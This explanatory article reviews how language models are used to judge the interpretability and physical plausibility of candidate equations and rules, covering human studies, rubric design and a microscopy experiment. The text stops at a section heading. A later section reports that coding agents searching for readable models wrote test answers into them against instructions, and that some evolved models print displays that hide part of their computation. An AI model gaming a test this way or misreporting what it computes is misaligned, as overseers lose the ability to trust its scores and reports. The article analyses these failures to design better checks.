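# Using language models to judge the interpretability and plausibility of other models

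## What is being judged, and why no formula settles it

Several equations, or several sets of if-then rules, will usually describe the same dataset about equally well, and software can now produce thousands of such candidate models. Some systems use a large language model as a judge to help choose among them. The judge scores or compares the candidates for how easy they are to understand, or how believable a specialist would find them. Before language models, people made these judgments themselves or used a formula instead. Both approaches are still in use, and their weaknesses explain why someone would try a language model.

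### Many equations, one dataset

Astronomers, for example, estimate H(z), the expansion rate of the universe at redshift z (a measure of how far back in time one is looking), and standard theory gives a short formula for it, the Friedmann equation. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) searched for a formula without using this theory. Its method generates every formula up to a chosen complexity from a small set of symbols, fits the constants in each to the data, and ranks the results. 201 formulas fitted a catalogue of supernovae better than the Friedmann equation did.

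Fit alone favours complicated formulas, so the method also ranks by description length, which is the amount of information needed to write down the formula, its constants and the remaining misfit. A later review, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), reports 38 formulas that beat the simple Friedmann equation on this score. The best-scoring formula has complexity 5, compared with 7 for the Friedmann equation. Some of the 38 have the same Taylor expansion as the Friedmann equation up to second order in z, so they behave almost identically over the limited range of the data.

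The review's answer is to collect more data, which is right but doesn't help someone who must pick a formula now. A cosmologist would probably keep the Friedmann equation because it follows from general relativity, a reason not found in the measurements or the count of symbols.

Automated model selection runs this kind of contest in a loop. The Automatic Statistician, a research system of the 2010s, searches over regression models that differ in their kernel, a function that sets how similar the values at two inputs should be. *The Automatic Statistician* (2015) describes a search that starts from a kernel for pure noise, expands it in every way a grammar allows, fits each expansion, keeps the best and repeats the process from there, up to a set depth. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2014) explains how the system then describes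 the winning model in English. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), an AI agent replaces the grammar and proposes the kernels.

"Best" in the Automatic Statistician's loop means best by the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC. In the form that *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) gives, with k for the number of parameters,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = \log p(y \mid \hat{\theta}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,k \log N$$

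where y is the data, N the number of observations and θ̂ the parameter values that fit best. Higher is better here; many textbooks multiply everything by −2, so that lower is better. The expression approximates the log evidence, meaning the log of the probability that the model assigns to the data once one averages over all its possible parameter values. In practice it works as a price. With 100 observations an extra parameter costs about 2.3 units of log-likelihood, and with 10,000 observations about 4.6, and a parameter that doesn't earn back its cost makes the model worse.

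BIC scores a formula only on its fit and its number of parameters, so two formulas that match on both tie exactly, even if one is a straight line in temperature and the other takes the cosine of a patient's ID number. It doesn't consider what the variables mean, whether the units agree, or whether an effect has a direction that anyone in the field would find plausible. Description length adds a penalty for the symbols in the formula, but this only measures the formula's length.

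### Understanding a model and believing it

The missing quality is usually called interpretability, a word that has never had an agreed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined and often subjective. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human. For choosing between candidate models, a more usable definition is how well a given reader can understand a candidate and work with it. The reader matters because a formula that a physicist understands at a glance may be opaque to a nurse.

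Simulatability is the narrower question of whether a reader can predict a model's outputs from its written form alone. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses the term for transparency of the entire model, as distinct from its separate parts or the algorithm that trained it. Because simulatability is narrower, it can be measured. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did so by showing people formulas, asking multiple-choice questions about the output, and counting the right answers.

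Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility and justifiability. A model is more comprehensible if the user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints imposed by the user's prior knowledge. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable. A model can also be both comprehensible and justifiable without being plausible. Two of their example rules predict that a city has a high quality of living, one because it hosted the Summer Olympics, the other because at least one record was made there and it has at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are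 easy to apply and neither contradicts anything people know, but users rated the Olympic rule highly and the other one poorly.

Domain plausibility is the same idea with a specialist as the user. A model is plausible if someone who knows the subject would accept its account of how the subject works. This depends on the specialist as much as on the model. Specialists can find a false model plausible, or consider a true one absurd for decades, so a judge that scores plausibility is estimating their opinion.

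Fürnkranz and colleagues found no sign that people consider shorter rules more plausible, although designers of learning algorithms have mostly assumed that shorter models do better on all of these counts. The researchers made 158 pairs of rules, one shorter than the other but covering about as many cases, and asked paid crowd workers to judge on a five-step scale which was more plausible. They collected 1,002 judgments. In two of the four domains, traffic accidents and film ratings, length made no detectable difference. For city living standards and poisonous mushrooms, people preferred the longer rule, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.20 and 0.37 respectively.

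Part of that preference came from misreading "and". Many people take it to combine groups, as in "friends and colleagues", but in a rule it means that every condition must hold. A second round of the experiment therefore screened workers with questions that only someone who read "and" logically could answer. The preference disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). A third experiment showed workers how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. A higher hit rate made a rule seem more plausible (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect, so a rule that was right for 29 of 55 films could seem slightly more plausible than one that was right for 518 of 995.

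These were lay readers, and Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose domains where such readers could follow a rule but not check it, so the results are weak evidence about specialists. One older study in their review did have a similar result with medical experts, who in 1993 rejected the rules from a decision-tree program as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute. Other studies in the review measured how accurately and quickly people could *use* a model, and found that people did worse with larger models. These findings don't conflict, because a short rule is easier to apply but a doctor may still find it too short to be convincing.

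### Why proxies disappoint

Doshi-Velez and Kim rank tests of interpretability by how closely they match real use. In the most realistic tests, domain experts do their actual work with the model; for example, doctors use it to make diagnoses. In the next level, people who need not be experts do a simplified task: they choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change to alter a prediction. The least realistic tests involve no people and instead measure a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. These tests cost by far the least, but they should be used only after human experiments have shown that the proxy tracks what readers need.

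The best-known warning comes from topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a text collection into lists of words that tend to occur together. Researchers usually compared these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it wasn't fitted on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. They added a word from elsewhere to a topic's five most probable words and asked eight crowd workers to spot the intruder, which is easy if the topic's words are clearly related. For one topic, the five words were *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*, and seven of the eight workers picked *taxis* instead of the added word.

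The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen text best, but its topics scored worst with people. It also did badly on a companion task, where workers had to find the topic that didn't belong to a document. It led on log-likelihood in only three of the six combinations of collection and topic number, though it led in five on predictive rank, a related measure. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the test may be partly responsible for the low human scores, since this model finds topics that resemble each other, and an intruder from a similar topic may be hard to spot. Still, across all the models, higher likelihood went with *lower* human scores on the word task, whereas a measure of readability should rise with those scores.

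Statistical criteria closer to BIC also failed to identify the settings that worked best for people in *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (Hoernle, Gal and colleagues, 2019). The candidate models divided the log of a museum water-flow simulation into periods, and one setting governed how long the periods lasted. A setting of 5 scored best on two information criteria. But when people had to match a snapshot to one of two periods, they did best at settings of 100 to 150, with 82 per cent correct at 100 against 53 per cent for periods cut at random. The study recruited 240 people but covered only two sessions of the simulation. It also gives some support for automation, since a version that inferred the setting from the data ranked among the top five on both criteria and people scored 70 per cent with it, though the human test was needed to establish this.

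Proxies designed for interpretability might work better than likelihood, but they disagree with one another. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained hundreds of sufficiently accurate models per dataset, using decision trees for three datasets and neural networks for a fourth. They scored the models on four proxies: number of nodes, number of features used, average path length through the tree, and average number of distinct features along a path. In simulation, they treated one proxy as the true human preference and checked where the best model by that proxy would have ranked if the search had optimised a different one. Sometimes it ranked far down the list. They also found that the right measure, computed on a small sample of data points, could beat the wrong measure computed accurately. This suggests that a little noisy evidence from actual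 readers may be more useful than an exact calculation of the wrong proxy.

### Asking people, and asking a language model instead

Lage and colleagues then used human responses to guide the search for an interpretable model. They sought the model M that maximises p(X|M)·p(M), where the likelihood p(X|M) rewards fit to the data X and the prior p(M) rewards interpretability. The likelihood takes little compute, so they first collected a varied set of models that all cleared an accuracy threshold. Each evaluation of the prior required a user study, in which participants received a model and a data point and worked out the model's prediction. The faster they were on average, the higher the model scored. After each round, the researchers used a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next candidate.

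Over ten rounds, response times fell to about the level of the models that scored best on the standard proxies. The search ended at trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and at trees with few features on the census data, so no single proxy would have worked for both. The participants were machine learning researchers who took the whole series of quizzes. An earlier pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk had failed because workers varied so much that the optimisation wasn't worth the money.

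*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) presents ML-PIE, which needs less input from its user and estimates interpretability for that user alone. While an evolutionary search generates formulas, the system shows the user two at a time, and the user clicks the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these clicks to score formulas on six features, including total size, number of constants and how deeply functions are nested. The search optimizes both this score and accuracy. To reduce the number of clicks needed, the system shows the formulas whose scores are most uncertain.

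In a study of 61 engineering students, Virgolin and colleagues found that most users' rankings were fairly similar but that some pairs disagreed strongly. Personalising the search brought only a modest gain. Among the more complex formulas for Boston house prices, students preferred the personalised results to those from a search that minimised size by a margin of about 20 per cent, but on German credit data they preferred the size-minimising search by about 7 per cent. For simpler formulas, the method hardly mattered. The students were also never told what the variables stood for, so their choices could show which notation they preferred but not whether a formula made sense as an account of house prices. Even if they had been able to judge that, the network's six features would not have captured it.

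The other problem, which Virgolin and colleagues raise, is that human feedback may be too slow to steer the search. A run took about ten minutes and produced 256 formulas in each of 50 generations, or 12,800 in all, but only about half the runs collected 100 clicks or more. Specialists, whose opinion matters most for domain plausibility, are scarcer than students and cost more. Human modellers also disagree among themselves.

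In 2009, Chang and colleagues had already suggested using a computational proxy that simulates human judgments as a solution. A language model looks like such a proxy. It can consider what variable names mean as well as how many there are, and it has trained on much specialist writing. It can also take the same prediction tests as a human reader and judge every candidate in a large search for a small fraction of an expert's fee.

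The judge receives the candidate model in readable form, such as an equation with named variables, a list of rules, or a description of a learned feature. It usually also receives a few lines about the data and the intended reader, and a rubric, which gives the criteria and scale for scoring. A vision-language model can also take a plot of the fitted curve. The judge returns a score or a choice between two candidates, often with a short written reason.

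The builder has to make sure that the text the judge reads describes the model that will actually be used. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, the agent writes down what it expects of each kernel before the constants are tuned to the data. For one of the headline discoveries, the agent expected periodic patterns at several scales, but the tuned kernel did not use them, so a judge that read only the agent's note would have scored the wrong model.

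In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, a language-model judge belongs on the bottom level, with tree depth and node counts, because no human takes part. It is a far richer proxy than those measures, and its written reasons can sound like a human reader's. But like them, it still has to be checked against human judgment. Until someone has compared its scores with those of the people it stands in for, a high score does not show that those people would rate the candidate highly.

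## Writing the criterion as a rubric

Whoever writes the rubric makes some of the decisions that appear to be the judge's. In a 2026 microscopy experiment, one line of the rubric determined most of the main result.

### A rubric that chose a physical law

In a ferroelectric material, a voltage pulse from a fine conducting tip can reverse the electric polarisation of a small region, called a domain. In *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) looked for a law that gives the domain's radius r from the pulse's voltage V (1 to 10 volts) and duration t (0.01 to 10 seconds). An automated microscope tried five random pulses on a thin film of lead zirconate titanate, then ten rounds of five more, for 55 measurements in all.

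The candidate laws came from PySR, a symbolic regression program that builds formulas from simple operations, fits the constants in each, and keeps altering and recombining the ones that fit the data better. It returned a range of formulas, from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. Google's Gemini then scored each from 0 to 10 for physical plausibility, and the software selected the top-scoring law without considering fit again. For the next round, it modelled that law's errors and picked five new pulses where the errors looked large or uncertain.

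Among formulas whose error is close to the lowest, PySR selects the one with the largest drop in log error per added unit of complexity. On the final data it selected r = 0.0067V, because adding voltage to a constant formula improved the fit a great deal and adding time improved it only modestly. Gemini gave that law 2 out of 10. It gave 8 to r = V(0.0008 log t + 0.0078), which resembles creep, a regime in which the domain's edge slows down as it moves out of the tip's field. Slautin and colleagues conclude that automated discovery needs an evaluator with knowledge of physics.

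However, the first physics rule in Gemini's prompt required a law to depend on both t and V, and capped any constant or single-variable law at 2. Gemini cited this rule to explain the low score. The voltage-only law therefore got the highest score it could, and a few lines of code could have rejected it without any knowledge of physics. The prompt also favoured the eventual winner over the other laws that used both variables, because it gave slow or logarithmic growth over time as an example of correct scaling.

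The physics behind the cap is also debatable. The same prompt lists equilibrium scaling, in which voltage alone sets the final size, as a recognised family of models, and Gemini classed r = 0.0067V as a simplified member of it. Slautin and colleagues concede that the rule may penalise valid limiting cases like this one. The rule is a reasonable assumption for short pulses, but a human made that assumption, and the score of 2 out of 10 adds no evidence for it.

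At each round, they also tested how well three laws predicted the measurements collected afterwards: the law with the lowest error, PySR's pick and the judge's pick. Averaged over the rounds, the judge's picks did about as well as the lowest-error laws, and their accuracy varied less. So choosing by plausibility seems to have sacrificed little accuracy. The researchers warn that this isn't a rigorous validation, because the later points were not random and few remained towards the end. The software had chosen those points to probe the errors of the judge's own picks. Comparing the judge's picks with the lowest-error law that depends on both variables would have separated Gemini's contribution from the cap's.

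Slautin and colleagues find further support in a 2023 experiment on a barium titanate film, where a law of the form Vᵃ log t beat other laws that experts had written down in advance. But that result was already public, so it could have reached Gemini through its training or the literature summary in its prompt. Gemini cites the summary by page when explaining its score of 8, although a GPT-based research tool wrote the summary and nobody curated it. The researchers call the score a heuristic rather than proof of correctness, and suggest human-reviewed rules, a verified literature database and calibration against experts.

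### Score one candidate or compare two

Gemini scored each law separately. The usual alternative is to show the judge two candidates and ask which is better. This can reveal small differences that a coarse scale misses, and *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which comparisons were typically more reliable than separate scores.

One argument against comparing candidates in pairs is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The 12,800 formulas that one run of Virgolin and colleagues' system produced would make about 82 million pairs. A knockout tournament needs only 12,799 comparisons, but it assumes that a candidate that beats the winner of an earlier match would also have beaten the loser. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used two Llama 3 models as judges and found that this assumption failed in 8 to 11 per cent of samples.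 In those samples, the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing the third sometimes reversed the order of the other two. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes a related inconsistency, in which the answer that scored lower when rated separately wins the direct comparison.

Comparisons also seem easier to sway with style. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the one the judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and left its content alone. Preferences flipped in about 35 per cent of the comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the judge scored the answers separately. In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, which a program had verified. Separate scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of these pairs, while judges making comparisons declared a tie in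 only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt offered that option. (The judges were open models from 2024, answering without written reasoning, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones.)

Candidate models that fit the same data about equally well will often be about equally plausible too, so near-ties matter a lot here. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of answers almost the same average score, 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, but still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often picked a different winner when the comparison was repeated. Separate scores are therefore the safer default for a long list of candidates. Comparisons can help with a shortlist if the judge may declare a tie and sees each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the choice.

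### One score or separate axes

Gemini had to combine six physics rules and a complexity penalty into one score. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, objects that such a score is hard to reproduce, hides the reasons behind it and takes a strong judge to get right. A compound question also lets one conspicuous feature dominate the score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model judging a coding agent's work answered three narrower questions, about the requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave 75.2 to 76.4 per cent accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3 per cent. The gain is small, and some of it may come from averaging rather than from the narrower questions.

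*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) goes further and puts each criterion in a separate request to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for the others. An equation that looks like a famous law could easily cause this effect.

Separate axes help only if they don't overlap. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that when criteria depend on each other, one error is penalized several times. In the microscopy rubric, a law that omits t breaks the rule about using both variables, the rule that r should increase with t, and the rule about early and late growth. The rubric also counts simplicity twice, as a preference in the rules and as a penalty at the end, even though PySR has already traded it off against fit.

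Splitting also has a drawback. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that on tasks where completeness matters, a judge that reads the whole response with a detailed rubric can outperform one that checks small items, because omissions are harder to notice piece by piece. A judge that checks small items could likewise approve an equation whose every term makes sense but which leaves out an effect that any specialist would expect. One of the axes should therefore require the judge to identify what is missing.

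Each axis also needs a scale. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes-or-no criteria, on the grounds that a graded scale needs more design and more subjective calibration. The numbers on a graded scale can also affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric scales but kept each level's description, then converted the scores back. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would have given the same verdicts apart from its usual noise, but the change affected every judge tested to some degree. A few levels with a concrete description for each are probably easier to apply consistently than Gemini's range of 7 to 9 for "mostly correct, minor issues".

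The rubric's wording matters too. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures its effect by asking the same judge the same question in two phrasings. A judge can give the same wrong answer both times, so stability is only a minimum requirement. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that rewording generally shifted scores less when the system first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. At the least, the rubric's wording should be identical for every candidate.

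A more demanding check is to reverse the criterion and see whether the judge changes its verdict to match. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with rubrics for medical conversations. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as it should have in only 17 per cent of cases for one set of answers and 32 per cent for another. Some of the reversed rubrics may have been faulty, and a stronger judge may do much better, but the test is easy to repeat. For the microscopy rubric, one would tell the judge that r should *fall* as voltage rises and see whether the scores drop sharply.

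Rewriting the rubric clauses that several judges disagree about can increase their agreement with one another without detectably improving their agreement with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On news summaries, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with one another rose by 0.069, while rewriting randomly chosen clauses had almost no effect. Agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, 95 per cent interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved reliably. The rewriting may have led the judges to share a reading of the clause that the experts didn't hold, so testing whether a revised rubric is better requires comparing the judges' ratings with the experts'.

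### What the judge sees

A judge of domain plausibility needs the formula, the meaning of each variable, the units and the conditions of measurement. Without variable names, it can judge only notation, as the students in Virgolin and colleagues' study had to. But names and familiar shapes also make it easier for the judge to recall a formula. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that well-known physical equations are probably in the training data of language models, which makes them poor tests of discovery. A high score from a judge may likewise mean only that it has seen the formula before. A builder can score the same candidates with and without variable names to find out how much the scores depend on the names.

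A summary of the literature can give the judge knowledge it may lack, but it also passes on any errors it contains. The judge can also end up rating resemblance to the summary instead of plausibility. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in a system that grades answers to questions about images. In that system, a language model extracts a value from the answer, and code compares it with the correct one. When the model was also shown the correct values and the image, the share of answers with no final result that it wrongly credited rose from 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. The model may have copied the correct value instead of looking for one in the answer.

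A plot of the fitted curve can reveal a kink or a runaway tail that is hard to spot in the algebra. But if the plot also shows the data, the judge may credit the formula for a pattern that is only in the points. In Yu and colleagues' test, giving the grader only the image raised the same error rate to 14.1 per cent. Fit statistics are better left out when the selection rule already counts fit, because a judge that sees a low error may reward it a second time.

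### Give code whatever code can check

Yu and colleagues sort their criteria by who can check them. If a program can compare a value with a known target, it does so, and a language model judges only what is left. They also mark some criteria as essential, and the total score is

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

where $\tilde s_k$ is the score on criterion k and $w_k$ its weight. Each m is 0 or 1. The content gate $m_{\text{content}}$ drops to 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so no amount of merit elsewhere can make up for it. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) uses a milder version, in which breaking a "red-line" rule limits the maximum score. Gemini's cap of 2 worked like that, except that the language model had to apply it.

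In Yu and colleagues' audit, removing the code checks barely changed accuracy on ordinary answers (95.3 per cent without them, 95.0 with them), but the share of deliberately deceptive answers that earned undeserved credit rose from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent. The gap is modest, though it matters more if a search can repeatedly exploit the errors that the checks would have caught. Yu and colleagues also insist that code should check a value, never a language model's verdict. If a model is asked whether a formula is monotonic, a program that only confirms the model answered "yes" does not test the formula.

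How much code can take over depends on the material. Han and Kim planned to hand some of their 75 criteria for summaries and conversations to four simple text checkers, and the model in charge of the transfer found no criterion that fitted. Equations are much easier, because a program can read and evaluate them directly. The microscopy rubric could be split like this, with every check running over the measured range of 0.01 to 10 seconds and 1 to 10 volts:

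| Requirement | Check in code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The law uses both inputs | Vary t and V one at a time; the prediction must change by more than the measurement error | r = 0.0067V fails on t |
| The radius never shrinks with a longer or stronger pulse | Neither slope may be negative | The logarithmic law passes; its slope in V is negative only below about 0.00005 seconds |
| The units agree | No sum may mix units, though fitted constants may carry them | ReLU[0.0175(t + V − 4.5927)] fails, because it adds seconds to volts |
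| The law has no singularities | Every predicted radius must be finite and non-negative | The logarithmic law passes; it breaks down only near t = 0 |

The original rubric had no rule about units. After the first five measurements, PySR itself chose the ReLU formula that fails on units (ReLU replaces negative values with zero). Slautin and colleagues considered this formula relatively well grounded because it uses both inputs and includes a threshold. The slope check allows a flat line so that a law without t is marked down only once. The table leaves out complexity because PySR already counts it.

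The first check should be conditional. If pulses of different lengths at the same voltage leave domains of the same size, within measurement error, a voltage-only law is acceptable and the requirement to use t should go. The builder should settle this and write the remaining questions before seeing any candidates, much as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* recommends, so that nobody tailors them to a favourite. The judge would then get three questions about each surviving law, each in a separate request:

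1. **Mechanism.** Name a mechanism of domain growth that would produce this dependence on t and V. Score 2 if it operates in this film under these conditions, 1 if it operates only under other conditions, and 0 if you can name none.
2. **Omissions.** Would a specialist expect an effect within the measured range that this formula cannot produce? Answer yes or no, and name the effect.
3. **Constants.** Could a materials scientist say what each fitted constant measures? Answer yes or no for each.

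The first two questions concern plausibility and the third interpretability, so the answers should stay separate until the selection rule combines them. No preferred shape, such as a logarithm, appears in any of the questions. The judge's answers to these questions also deserve the least trust. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language-model judges agreed with human experts 78 to 84 per cent of the time on whether a research plan met its requirements, but only 50 to 66 per cent on clear execution, a more subjective criterion.

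Three of the final laws that Slautin and colleagues discuss would pass all four checks. They all have the same gap, which the second question should bring out: the weakest pulses made no domain at all, but each law predicts a positive radius for every pulse in the range. The first question is harder. Slautin and colleagues consider the linear law oversimplified, but they can link both the square-root law and the logarithmic one to known mechanisms. The laws' predictions for a pulse of 7 volts, in the units of the fitted formulas, are as follows, with the rejected voltage-only law for comparison:

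| Law | 0.01 s | 1 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.0067V | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| r = (0.00052t + 0.0058)V | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| r = (0.00194√t + 0.00493)V | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| r = (0.000786 log t + 0.00781)V | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.067 |

The logarithmic law predicts that the longest pulse makes a domain 2.3 times as wide as the shortest, while the voltage-only law predicts no difference. Repeated pulses at 7 volts should distinguish these two laws without a judge. Distinguishing the logarithmic law from the square-root law would take more precise measurements, since their predictions differ by only about 15 to 20 per cent.

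## Testing whether a reader can use the model

The three rubric questions for the microscopy laws call for the judge's opinion, but a builder can also ask the judge to use a law. For example, the builder can ask what radius the logarithmic law predicts for a one-second pulse of 7 volts, or what voltage would give a radius of 0.05 at the same duration. Code can calculate both answers (0.055 and about 6.4 volts), so marking doesn't depend on opinion. A candidate's score is the share of questions that a language model answers correctly after reading the candidate.

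Such a test measures simulatability, not plausibility, with a language model as the reader.

### Two hundred questions with known answers

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 tests of this kind for regression models. The work is meant to produce statistical tools that AI agents can read when they analyse data, since most existing tools print their results for people. Each test starts with synthetic data from a known function, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature x₂ that has no effect. A program fits the candidate to the data and prints the fitted model as text. A language model, GPT-4o in most of the experiments, receives only this text and one question. It passes if its answer is correct, or close enough when the answer is a number.

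On the data above, ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) produced the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The language model passed three of the four tests that Singh and colleagues show for this equation. It failed the inverse question, which was to find the value of x₀ that would produce a given output. The equation contains every number needed, and the answer takes some subtraction and one division. Singh and colleagues attribute this failure to the form of the printed equation, because a decision tree would have listed its predicted values in its leaves, where the language model could look them up.

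The tests fall into six categories. The pass rates below are for single questions, pooled over all the models that Singh and colleagues tried:

| Category | Tests | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which feature matters most? | 97% |
| Point simulation | 43 | What is the output for this input? | 90% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | Does the output rise or fall when this feature increases? | 82% |
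| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which input would give this output? | 25% |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Can a reader compute the model in ten operations or fewer? | 81% |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | What is the output when the data contain an exponential decay? | 48% |

These rates depend on GPT-4o's arithmetic as well as on the candidates. When twelve features all affected the output, it predicted the output correctly only 24 per cent of the time, although anyone with a calculator could do the sum with some patience. Letting the language model run code would not fix the test, because it could then answer most of these questions about any candidate that is printed in full, however long, and the score would no longer separate readable candidates from unreadable ones.

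### A search for models that pass

Singh and colleagues set 157 of the tests aside and used the other 43 to guide a search for models. A coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edited a Python class that fits a model, predicts with it and prints it. After each edit, the agent ran the 43 tests, measured prediction error on 65 tabular datasets, recorded both results and tried another idea. Nine runs of this search produced 467 working models.

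The researchers compared these evolved models with 16 standard methods. For accuracy, they ranked all the models by error on each dataset, averaged the ranks and scaled them from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Some of the results were:

| Model | Description | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (baseline) | Neural network pretrained on tables | 0.16 | 17% |
| Linear regression (baseline) | One slope per feature | 0.60 or worse | 69% |
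| HingeEBM (evolved) | Bent lines plus a correction that it doesn't print | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | Boosted trees, with a simpler equation for display | 0.36 | 80% |
| TinyDTDepth2 (evolved) | Decision tree with four leaves | 0.59 | 71% |
| SmartAdditive (evolved) | Sum of one curve per feature | 0.62 | 73% |

None of the baselines was both accurate and easy to read. HingeEBM seems to be both, as it predicts almost as well as TabPFN and passes four times as many tests.

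The search sometimes exploited the imperfect score in a crude way, by producing models with the test answers written into them. The agent's instructions prohibited writing in the answers without building a real model, but some models, most prominently from Codex at its highest effort setting, scored high on the 43 development tests and much lower on the held-out ones. When Singh and colleagues inspected these models, they often found the answers to the development tests in the printed text.

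Among the 228 models without large drops, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65. Because that figure leaves out the models with large drops, it overstates how far a builder could trust a development score alone. However, a model's score could drop without any cheating because the mix of questions changed. Only 2 of the 43 development tests were inverse questions, compared with 26 of the 157 held-out ones.

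Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions and answers from the agent behind an interface. Because code computes the answers, a builder could also generate new questions with new numbers for every candidate, which would make memorised answers useless.

### When the printed text is not the model

HingeEBM succeeds partly because the text it prints doesn't match what it computes. For each feature, it first fits a line that can bend at two points. If the errors still show enough of a pattern, it then fits an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to them. An EBM is a sum of flexible curves, and on its own it was one of the baselines that scored badly for readability. The prediction is the sum of the two stages. The printed text omits the second stage, reduces the first to a single slope per feature, and carries the heading "Ridge Regression", which is not the method that produced it.

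Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. HingeEBM printed

$$y = 1.9688\,x_0 + 0.5194\,x_1 + 1.5351\,x_2 - 0.1190$$

The slope for x₂ is about right above zero but five times too steep below it. When x₂ is −2 and the other features are zero, this equation gives −3.19, whereas the function that generated the data gives −0.6. Singh and colleagues write that the hidden EBM captures the bend, so the model's real prediction should be much closer to −0.6. A reader who calculated correctly from the text would therefore get the model's prediction wrong.

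The model passes 71 per cent of the tests, probably in part because each test fits it afresh to synthetic data, often from a simple linear function. The hidden second stage then has little to correct, and the printed equation is close to the whole model. The accuracy rank comes from 65 other datasets, where the second stage may correct much more. The two scores may therefore describe quite different fitted models, even though both come from the same Python class.

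Eight of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues highlight have a display designed separately from the predictor. Another model from the search, RidgeRFResid, prints a linear equation but adds a correction from a random forest of 100 trees that the display doesn't show. Singh and colleagues treat this separation as a useful design pattern, and it may be one for an agent that only needs a rough idea of which features matter. But it is a serious fault when the winning candidate is chosen based on the displayed text.

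SmartAdditive shows more of what it computes. It prints a feature's slope only if a straight line accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in that feature's curve, and otherwise prints the curve as a table. It was also far less accurate than HingeEBM, which suggests that HingeEBM appears to escape the trade-off partly because its printout omits part of what it computes.

A program can catch this problem without a judge. It can turn the printed text back into a function, run that function and the real model on the same data, and compare the predictions. If the predictions differ by more than the measurement error, the builder can reject the candidate or score its accuracy using only the printed version.

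### How much depends on the language model that reads

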